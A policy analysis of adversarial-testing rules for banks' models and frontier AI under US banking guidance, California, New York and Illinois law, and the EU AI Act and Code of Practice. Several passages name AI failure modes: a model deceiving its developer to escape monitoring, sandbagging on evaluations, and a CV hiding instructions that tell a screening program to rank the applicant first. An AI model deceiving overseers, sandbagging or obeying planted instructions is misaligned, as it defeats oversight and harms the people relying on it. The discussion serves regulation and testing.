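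The OCC insists that the framework creates no expectations for banks. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it. Many will probably do so anyway, to learn what an examiner may ask. SR 11-7 gained much of its influence in the same way, and guidance written for examiners may well influence a bank's testing more than guidance addressed to the bank.

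### Model tests that bind banks

The law requires some tests of banks and their models. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Federal Reserve to run annual stress tests of bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets, and those companies must also run their own tests periodically. In the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2025, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by about a third. The Federal Reserve estimates how much capital each bank would lose in such a recession, and the result helps determine how much extra capital the bank must hold. A bank that holds less than required faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

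These tests are severe but not adversarial, since the Federal Reserve writes essentially the same recession for everyone and publishes it beforehand.

Backtesting is mandatory for banks that use their own models to calculate capital for market risk, the risk of losses when prices move. The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, sets the rules, which bind banks once countries have written them into law. The test concerns value-at-risk. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is $10 million, its model predicts losses above $10 million on only 1% of trading days. Each day with a larger loss is an "exception".

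A year has about 250 trading days, so a sound model should produce 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions on average. The actual number varies by chance. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions follows the binomial distribution:

P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250−*k*)

Here C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Adding up the probabilities shows how often a sound model reaches each of the Basel Committee's three zones. The last column repeats the calculation for a flawed model that produces exceptions on 2% of days, twice as often as it should.

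| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Sound model | Flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.025% | 3.0% |

The multipliers come from the Basel Committee's revised market-risk standard. In the yellow zone they are 1.70, 1.76, 1.83, 1.88 and 1.92 for five, six, seven, eight and nine exceptions. The bank applies the multiplier to the average of its modelled risk over the previous 60 trading days. If that average is $100 million, a bank in the green zone needs $150 million for this part of its capital requirement, one with seven exceptions needs $183 million, and one in the red zone needs $200 million. Under the older Basel rules, which still apply in countries that have not yet implemented the revised standard, the multiplier starts at 3 and rises to 4, the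 same maximum increase of a third.

A sound model has about one chance in nine of ending a year in the yellow zone, so a few extra exceptions do not prove that a model is bad. Landing in the red zone is much stronger evidence of a bad model, since a sound model would reach it about once in 4,000 years. The test's weakness is that it can miss a bad model. The flawed model in the table stays in the green zone 44% of the time, and its bank then faces no penalty.

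The test also ignores when exceptions occur and how large they are. Four exceptions in one week may mean the model reacts too slowly to a crisis, but they count the same as four spread over a year. SR 11-7, the non-binding guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC, recommended checking for such clusters, so it was more demanding on this point than the basic count of exceptions.

When a bank's backtesting results fall in the yellow zone, supervisors presume that its multiplier should rise unless the bank can demonstrate otherwise. Under SR 26-2, by contrast, the examiner has to make the case against the bank. Backtesting also has a named method, a numerical threshold and a financial consequence, all of which the guidance lacks. But it isn't adversarial, because the test cases come from the market and nobody chooses them to expose a weakness. A poor model can therefore pass easily in a calm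 year.

### The British position

The United Kingdom's supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, lies between the American guidance and the binding tests. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published it in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs poorly.

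SS1/23 is a supervisory statement, not a rule, and it has no equivalent of the red zone. But the PRA expects each bank to assess itself against the principles, plan how to close any gaps and make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. That manager cannot easily dismiss the principles as optional. The PRA also decides whether a bank may use its own capital models, which gives the bank another reason to take the PRA's expectations seriously.

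SS1/23 covers AI more broadly than SR 26-2 does. Under the British definition, a model can produce qualitative as well as quantitative output, and the PRA did not exclude generative AI. A bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications may therefore have to treat it as a model and have it independently validated. In the United States, SR 26-2 would not cover the same system.

### For and against flexible guidance

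The best argument for flexibility is that banks' models differ greatly. A large bank can have hundreds or thousands, and fully validating each one every year would take up scarce experts' time on models that hardly matter. Some techniques also do not fit new technology. Back-testing, for example, compares a forecast with an outcome, but a chatbot's explanation of a mortgage has no later outcome to check. The American Banker opinion piece criticizes the new guidance but accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing thoughtful use of them. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools for making sure these systems operate safely.

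The history of SR 11-7 gives little support to another argument for guidance, that it is easier to update than law. The agencies took 15 years to replace the guidance, and when they did, they left out the newest technology because that technology was changing too fast.

One of critics' two main worries is that banks no longer know what will satisfy an examiner. The American Banker piece predicts that examiners will still ask a bank how it tests generative AI and who challenges the results, although no federal guidance describes a good answer. Banks gain freedom, but a cautious bank might have preferred a list of recommended tests.

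The other worry is that banks will test less. Under SR 11-7, a validator in a dispute with the head of lending could warn that examiners would object to a weak test. This gave validators some of the influence that effective challenge requires, but the new guidance makes the warning less credible. A bank still has reason to avoid bad models because it bears much of the loss, but other banks and the deposit insurance fund bear part of the cost of a failure. The guidance changed less than eight months ago, which is too recent for loan losses to show whether testing has deteriorated.

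Some politicians want firmer supervision. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because these could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. State attorneys general have urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies on agentic AI, as Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

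The looser guidance seems tolerable for conventional models at the largest banks, because mandatory stress tests and backtesting still cover some of the biggest financial risks and examiners can still act against unsafe practices. The case for flexibility is weaker for generative and agentic AI. Stress tests and backtesting would not reveal that a customer can get a bank's chatbot to disclose another person's balance, or that a thief can trick a payment agent into sending money abroad. Adversarial testing could reveal both, but the federal model-risk guidance lets each bank decide whether to do it.

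## Laws that hold AI developers to tests they choose themselves

Under US state law, the developer of the model behind a bank's chatbot has much the same freedom over testing as the bank. California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk. Developers largely choose their own tests, and they must carry out red teaming only if they have promised to.

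### From a federal order to state law

An executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI models to report the results of their red-team tests to the federal government. Until NIST had written guidance on red teaming, developers had to report only on tests they had chosen to run, so a developer that had run none had little to report. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

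NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, outlasted the order. The framework groups its advice under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), and a 2024 supplement on generative AI recommends red teaming. NIST's advice is voluntary, but a developer can make it binding on itself under the state laws by writing it into its own published framework.

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, according to the California Legislature's summary. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), proposed principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'".

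The legislature then turned to SB 53. An earlier draft still required annual audits, but delayed them until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law does not require audits. Late changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made developers' assessments of their internally used models confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026.

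### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of the law's testing provisions apply only to *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

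A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that helps thousands of people commit small frauds would usually fall outside the definition.

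A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing these risks. The framework has to cover ten subjects, and several bear on testing. The developer must describe how it approaches:

- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them
- reviewing those assessments before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
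- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- assessing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

Neither "adversarial testing" nor "red teaming" appears in the law. A developer could apparently assess its thresholds with benchmarks alone, as long as it described this approach and followed it. The clause on third parties is also loose, since a developer might satisfy it by writing that it brings in outside experts when its safety team sees a need.

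SB 53 comes closest to mentioning adversarial testing in its definition of a critical safety incident, which developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exception is sensible, because a developer that had to report every success of its red team would have a reason to keep the team small.

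When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report by the time of release. The report must summarize the risk assessments the developer made under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. It does not have to publish the test questions, the number of attacks or the attack success rate. It can also redact information to protect trade secrets or security, though it must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The developer also sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models, by default every three months.

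Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A large developer that breaks its framework, misleads the public or fails to publish a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue to collect it. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

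The attorney general also has to find out about the violation. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a red-team test took place, and SB 53 gives no official an express right to inspect test records. But it protects employees who work on assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for reports. A tip from a member of the safety team is probably the most likely way for a skipped test to be discovered.

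### A developer deletes its promise

Suppose a large developer's framework contains this sentence: "Before each release, a red team will spend two weeks trying to get the model to help with biological weapons." The developer releases a model in March. On 1 June it deletes the sentence, and on 10 June it releases a second model that it has tested only with a benchmark.

In March the developer must run the full two weeks of red teaming promised in its framework. If the team stops after four days, the developer has failed to comply with the framework, even if the model is harmless. The transparency report must summarise the test and its results. If the developer reports that the four-day test lasted two weeks, it has also made a false statement, which is a separate ground for a penalty. Deleting the promise from the framework in June does not cure either violation.

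After the deletion, SB 53 no longer requires the developer to use a red team. If the change is "material", the developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so by 1 July. The law does not define "material", but a developer could hardly argue that removing its only adversarial test was immaterial. The law sets no standard for the justification, and no official has to approve it. A developer could apparently comply by writing that red teaming delayed its releases, though that would be embarrassing to publish.

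The developer still has to describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities and summarise its assessment of the June model. It can use the benchmark for both. If it also places the model on the EU market, it must carry out the adversarial testing that the AI Act separately requires.

Because of the 30-day period, the old promise may still be on the developer's website when the model is released on 10 June. The change may have taken effect on 1 June, with only its publication allowed to wait. Or the developer may have to follow its published framework until it publishes another, in which case the June release was a violation. SB 53 does not settle which reading is correct. The second better fits the law's purpose of transparency, and a developer that leaves an abandoned promise online also risks misleading people about its compliance. A cautious company would publish the change before releasing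 the model.

### Voluntary promises and deception law

A promise to test can have legal force even where no law like SB 53 applies. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC generally has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their decisions. A company with no duty to red-team its models can therefore break the law by falsely telling customers that it red-teams them.

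The FTC developed this approach largely in privacy cases. US companies often had no general duty to publish a privacy policy, but those that published one had to tell the truth in it. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, the company behind the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme. Gateway had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent, and then rented it to marketers. It later rewrote the policy and applied the new terms to information it had already collected. By analogy, an AI developer could drop a testing promise for future models, but that would not make its earlier claims about an existing model true.

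Deception law is an incomplete way to enforce safety tests. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim under Section 5, though it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019, for example, followed a breach of an earlier privacy order. The claim must also matter to customers, and a retailer that buys a chatbot may not care how the developer tested whether it could help with biological weapons. SB 53 removes that obstacle because California's attorney general has to prove only that a large developer did not follow its framework, not that it misled customers.

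### New York asks for more detail

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendments made the Act very similar to SB 53. It covers the same ten subjects, requires the same transparency reports and gives developers the same 30 days to justify a change. The worked example would have much the same result in New York.

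The two laws word their framework requirements slightly differently, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks as identical. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each subject, while the New York State Legislature's text requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. A developer that wrote only "we test our models appropriately" would have a harder time defending that in New York. Penalties there also rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

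The bigger difference may be that New York has a dedicated office to run the law. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which makes banks run annual penetration tests, and the developers pay its costs. The office is new and small; in September, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported its first full-time appointment. On 10 November the office opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Registration and enforcement staff make it more likely that someone will read the developers' frameworks, but they don't add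 any testing requirements.

The office can also write rules to implement the act, including extra reporting and publication requirements. It could plausibly use this power to specify what "in detail" means, for instance by requiring developers to state how long their red teams work. According to Spangler, Hochul has suggested that the state could go further and require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The act does not appear to let the office require such safeguards or impose a particular test, since the additional requirements it mentions all concern information.

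### Illinois adds an outside audit

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, after votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The act resembles the other two laws but adds a major requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois is the first state to require this (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

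The audits begin on 1 January 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the law on frameworks, recommends improvements to its compliance procedures and assesses its internal controls, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The developer must give the auditor access to all necessary materials. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither party may have a financial interest in the other and that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards.

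The act, as quoted by DLA Piper, calls for "an independent audit of compliance", which does not require the auditor to test the model. Crowell & Moring describe the audits more broadly, as examining "model risks and mitigations". In the worked example, an Illinois audit would probably expose the four-day test in March. It would not restore the promise that the developer deleted in June, because an audit of compliance checks the developer against its own framework.

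The public gets a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The state also gets the redacted copy, and DLA Piper finds no provision that expressly entitles any state body to the full report. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have given California's attorney general the unredacted report on request. In Illinois the developer decides what to redact, within limits set by the act, so a regulator might have to sue to read the most critical pages.

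Sources disagree on when the framework duty starts. DLA Piper reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that only the audit provisions start a year later. But in the bill text on the Illinois General Assembly's website, which the Senate passed and the House did not amend, the duty to write and follow a framework also begins on 1 January 2028. If that date stands, the first auditors will have little past compliance to check.

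| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Whistleblower protection in the AI law | Yes | No | Yes |

Other legislators have considered outside checks. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which a senator introduced in May, would add third-party verification to the RAISE Act. The full name of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes "Independent Evaluation". Virginia has told its officials to study whether a system of independent verifiers would work, according to DLA Piper.

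### The case for letting developers choose

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, is the fullest recent defence of the Californian model. It argues that if legislators act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Because developers hold much of the technical expertise, the law leaves them to design their own risk management, but requires them to disclose it and lets public bodies check their claims. Legislators can then draw on the disclosures when writing later laws.

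*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

This is a good argument against writing particular attacks into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring some kind of adversarial testing. The "verify" half of the formula is also weak in SB 53, which has no audits and relies heavily on developers' own summaries. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate, and call the law a first step.

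Some of the people making this argument have a stake in the approach, though the argument can still be judged on its merits. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the earlier California report, has since joined Anthropic, one of the main AI developers, and an adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI. Another contributor now works for the California office that receives developers' reports.

### Why a vague promise is safer

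If a developer promises two weeks of red teaming by ten specialists and sends only nine, it has broken its framework and can be fined. If a competitor promises "appropriate testing" and spends an afternoon on a benchmark, the attorney general would have to prove that this was not appropriate. The first developer has done far more testing but carries far more legal risk. Its lawyers may well advise it to adopt the competitor's wording and to justify the change as a need for flexibility.

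Developers also face some pressure to be specific. Customers and journalists can compare published frameworks, and a developer that deletes a specific commitment has to do it in public. California's attorney general could argue that an empty phrase does not "describe" an approach, so the developer has not published a compliant document. The words "in detail" in New York's law make that argument easier there. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make, although SB 53 gives no agency an express power to prescribe it.

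*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without strong third-party verification the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Illinois's audits should help with developers that quietly break precise promises. They will do much less about vague promises, because an auditor who has to check "appropriate testing" has almost nothing to measure. Audits could even make vague promises more attractive, since they raise the chance that a developer will be caught breaking a precise one. A legislature could remove much of this incentive by requiring every framework to include some adversarial testing and to state who does it and for how long, while leaving the methods to the developer.

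## What the EU AI Act requires and how its Code of Practice words the test

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to conduct adversarial testing, whatever the provider has committed to in its own framework. The Act does not specify who must do the testing or how long it must last. The Code of Practice supplies much of that detail, but its main clause on testing lists adversarial testing only as one example of a suitable method.

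### Two separate duties in Article 55

Article 55(1), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places four duties on providers of these models. Point (a) requires them to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". The testing must aim to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Point (b) requires providers to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. The other two points cover reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity.

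A provider must both conduct and document the testing, so it is in breach if its red team keeps no records. The testing must also be "of the model", which is narrower than the product customers see. A company's chatbot may have a separate filter that blocks dangerous questions before they reach the model. Testers who attack only the chatbot may learn mostly about the filter, and other firms can build products on the same model without it.

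The testing also needs to target systemic risks. A red team that spends its time getting a chatbot to insult customers may find real faults, but few people would consider them systemic risks.

Article 55 refers to "standardised protocols" without naming one. The phrase suits benchmarks better than adversarial testing, which cannot follow a fixed script. A protocol can still standardise details such as how many hours testers spend, what access they get and what counts as a successful attack.

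Point (a) has no "where appropriate" qualifier and no exception for small updates or for models that resemble earlier ones. It also doesn't specify a number of attacks, a minimum test length or an interval between tests. EU financial law specifies nearly all of this for banks' penetration tests, as well as how many years of experience the testers need.

Points (a) and (b) overlap, but a provider can fulfil one and breach the other. Suppose that in 3 of 400 attempts, a red team gets a model to give useful advice on growing a dangerous virus. The provider has done some adversarial testing, but under point (b) it still has to assess who could exploit the weakness, which steps they would still have to manage alone, and how many people they could harm. Then it has to reduce the risk. Another provider might write an excellent risk assessment based on published research, interviews with virologists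 and benchmark scores, but it has breached point (a) if nobody attacked the model.

Point (b) does not specify a method. It is broader than point (a) in one respect, because it expressly covers risks from a model's development, such as harm the model causes inside the company before anyone outside can use it.

### "As appropriate" and "where applicable"

Softer phrases appear in the texts around Article 55. According to the Act's explanation of these duties, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 114*, providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Article 55 does not specify when. The evaluation should include adversarial testing, "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing".

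The recital is loosely worded, but "as appropriate" most naturally qualifies the choice between internal and external testers. It does not make sense as permission to skip the testing, because the earlier part of the sentence includes testing without qualification. In any case, recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles, so the recital cannot make the duty in Article 55 optional.

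On point (b), the recital adds that providers should assess and mitigate systemic risks "continuously", for example through risk-management policies, monitoring after release and cooperation with other companies that build on the model.

Annex XI lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. Providers of models with systemic risk must include, "where applicable", a detailed description of their measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)". The same item covers adaptations of the model, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples).

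Article 55 requires providers to conduct adversarial testing and to document it, and it does not qualify the documentation requirement with "where applicable". That phrase appears in the annex, which only sets out what goes into a file. A provider might argue that it makes testing optional, since a company that ran no test has nothing to describe, but it more plausibly refers to things that some providers will not have, such as an external test or a fine-tuned version.

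The preceding item is firmer. Providers must describe their evaluation strategies in detail, including the results, criteria, metrics and method used to identify limitations. They can base this on public protocols or other methods, so the annex evidently allows tests that providers design themselves.

The annex's first section opens with another qualifier, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". That section applies to all general-purpose models and covers facts such as architecture and number of parameters. The second section, which mentions adversarial testing, does not include the qualifier.

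The "e.g." before "red teaming" makes red teaming one form of adversarial testing under the Act, so a provider could instead use a program that automatically generates thousands of jailbreak attempts. The wording does not establish whether an automated attack is good enough for a given model.

### The 2026 amendments and the dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It left Article 55 and Annex XI unchanged, so the wording above is current. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendments did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

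Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but not to every model. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, an online copy of the consolidated articles, gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. A provider that released one model in June 2025 and another in September 2025 may therefore sell both today and have a legal duty to test only the second. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026.

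One amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a binding decision that would have given the code general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its conclusion. Legislators made this change partly because they considered that codes have only "limited legal effect".

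From 2 December 2026, the amending regulation also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Testers who check whether a system can produce such material risk breaking the law. An explanatory passage in the regulation therefore lists red teaming and evaluation among the legitimate activities that the ban should not prevent, where national law provides a defence.

The ban covers not only systems built for this purpose but also any system that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate the material and lacks adequate safeguards, taking foreseeable misuse into account. A provider can hardly know whether its safeguards are adequate unless someone tries to get around them, but the ban, like the rules for high-risk systems, does not specify a test.

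### High-risk systems must withstand attacks

Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act apply to high-risk AI systems, such as programs that rank job applicants. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the current wording.

Article 9 requires testing as part of risk management. The tests must help the provider choose the best measures against the system's risks and must ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements. The provider must test before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it defined in advance, and may also test under real-world conditions. It must separately evaluate the risks that could arise from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

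Article 15 covers accidents and attacks separately. A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. It also "shall be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's technical solutions must address attacks such as data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err).

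A job applicant might add a line of white text to a CV, invisible to a human reader, that instructs a CV-screening program to rank the applicant first. Article 15 requires the program to resist this trick, and Article 9 requires tests that ensure it meets Article 15. The provider could test the program adversarially by writing 1,000 CVs with hidden instructions and deciding beforehand that no more than five may change the ranking. Or it could install a filter for invisible text and confirm on a standard sample that the filter works, without asking anyone to look for a way past it. Neither article expressly rules out the second approach.

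Article 55 requires adversarial testing but doesn't set how well the model must withstand it. Article 15 requires resilience, with no particular test specified to show it. The thresholds in Article 9 suit some adversarial tests better than others, because a provider can set a maximum attack success rate in advance but can't set a threshold for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of yet.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, whereas Article 55 explicitly requires only cybersecurity. The provider of a general-purpose model that often makes arithmetic mistakes does not breach Article 55 for that reason alone, but would have to act if the mistakes created a systemic risk.

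Readers who rely on the summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 15* page can mistake a requirement for a recommendation. The summary says high-risk systems "should be resilient" to errors, while the article itself uses "shall". The page warns that its summaries are not legally binding.

None of this testing is compulsory yet, because Articles 9 and 15 belong to the postponed rules for high-risk systems. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed areas of use and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market on the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

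The amendments could also narrow the two articles for some products, because they let the Commission limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where EU product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The amendments also repeat a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, to make the rule easier to find. Under it, a high-risk system that meets that law's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

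### Adversarial testing as an example

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) provides the detail for the most capable models. It contains ten commitments, broken down into measures and appendices. It mainly uses "will" rather than "shall" or "should", because signatories are describing what they undertake to do.

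A signatory first identifies the systemic risks that its model could pose. These always include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The signatory then analyses each risk, partly through model evaluations, which Measure 3.2 covers.

The evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art". They must examine what the model can do, what it tends to do, what its tools and surroundings enable it to do, or what effects it has. The methods must suit the model and the risk, and must "include open-ended testing" to find unexpected behaviours, the limits of the model's capabilities and emergent properties. Measure 3.2 also gives examples of methods.

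| Example in Measure 3.2 | What the testers do |
|---|---|
| Q&A sets | Put questions with known answers to the model |
| Task-based evaluations | Give the model a job, such as finding a flaw in a program |
| Benchmarks | Compare models on a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule |
| Red-teaming and other adversarial testing | Try to make the model fail, misbehave or reveal dangerous capabilities |
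| Human uplift studies | Compare how well people do a task with and without the model |
| Model organisms | Deliberately create a model with a bad trait, such as deceptiveness, and study it |
| Simulations | Observe the model in an artificial version of a real situation |
| Proxy evaluations for classified materials | Test a related skill, so that the questions do not reveal secrets |

The examples end with "and/or", and nothing in the sentence requires a signatory to use all of them or any particular one.

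The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a set that is "the minimum required", and its definitions also cover grammatical variations of each term. The methods must "include" open-ended testing, so a signatory cannot leave it out. Red teaming is not part of that minimum, because Measure 3.2 introduces it with "Examples of model evaluation methods are". In Article 55, by contrast, "including" comes directly before the adversarial testing.

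Open-ended testing can be adversarial, but it doesn't have to be. A tester could give a model an e-mail account and a week of simulated office work, then watch for anything surprising, without playing an attacker or trying to provoke a failure. Another tester with the same freedom might spend the week trying to persuade the model to steal files, which would be adversarial.

Red teaming may still be unavoidable for some risks. The chosen methods must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating the risk. If only an adversarial test could reveal a danger, a signatory could not use a Q&A set instead just because both are on the list. The glossary also defines the state of the art as going beyond the practices that providers of these models accept as best. Where red teaming is already normal practice for a risk, an evaluation without it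 would need a good alternative to count as state of the art.

But these arguments depend on the model and the risk, so a signatory that omits red teaming can dispute them case by case. It could not do so if Measure 3.2 required red teaming.

### From open-ended red teaming to open-ended testing

Three drafts of the Code were published, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final version of 10 July 2025. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, based a template for developers on the third draft and included a heading for open-ended red teaming. The final Code requires open-ended *testing* and lists red teaming among the examples in the next sentence.

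A heading in a template may paraphrase, so it is weaker evidence of the drafters' wording than the draft itself. If METR took the phrase directly from the draft, the final version widened the choice of methods, because a team can explore a model without playing an attacker. That would not mean the drafters wanted to discourage red teaming, since "testing" also covers useful exploration that few people would call red teaming, such as letting several copies of a model work together and watching what they do.

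### How good the evaluations must be

The Code has stricter requirements for the quality of evaluations than for the choice of method. Appendix 3 sets standards for the evaluations in a full risk assessment, whether they are benchmarks or red-team exercises.

Appendix 3.1 requires scientific rigour, which has three parts. *Internal validity* means that the result is accurate in the test setting. The glossary suggests several ways to show it, including repeated runs, keeping test questions out of the training data and using large enough samples. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them reveal the problem at least once is

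1 − 0.99^*n*

The chance of finding the problem is about 63% with 100 attempts and about 95% with 300. A team that stops after 100 attempts would miss the problem more than a third of the time.

*External validity* means that the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. A model that refuses a blunt request for a weapon recipe may still help someone who asks for one harmless-looking step at a time. *Reproducibility* means that others can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Red teaming is somewhat harder to reproduce because skilled attackers improvise, but testers can at least save the successful prompts so that others can replay them.

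Appendix 3.2 concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full capabilities. A model may refuse to answer questions about viruses that it is able to answer, and testers who score those refusals as wrong answers will underestimate the danger. A model might also perform badly on purpose when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce both risks. The appendix suggests, for example, giving the model more computing time, better prompts, extra tools or additional training.

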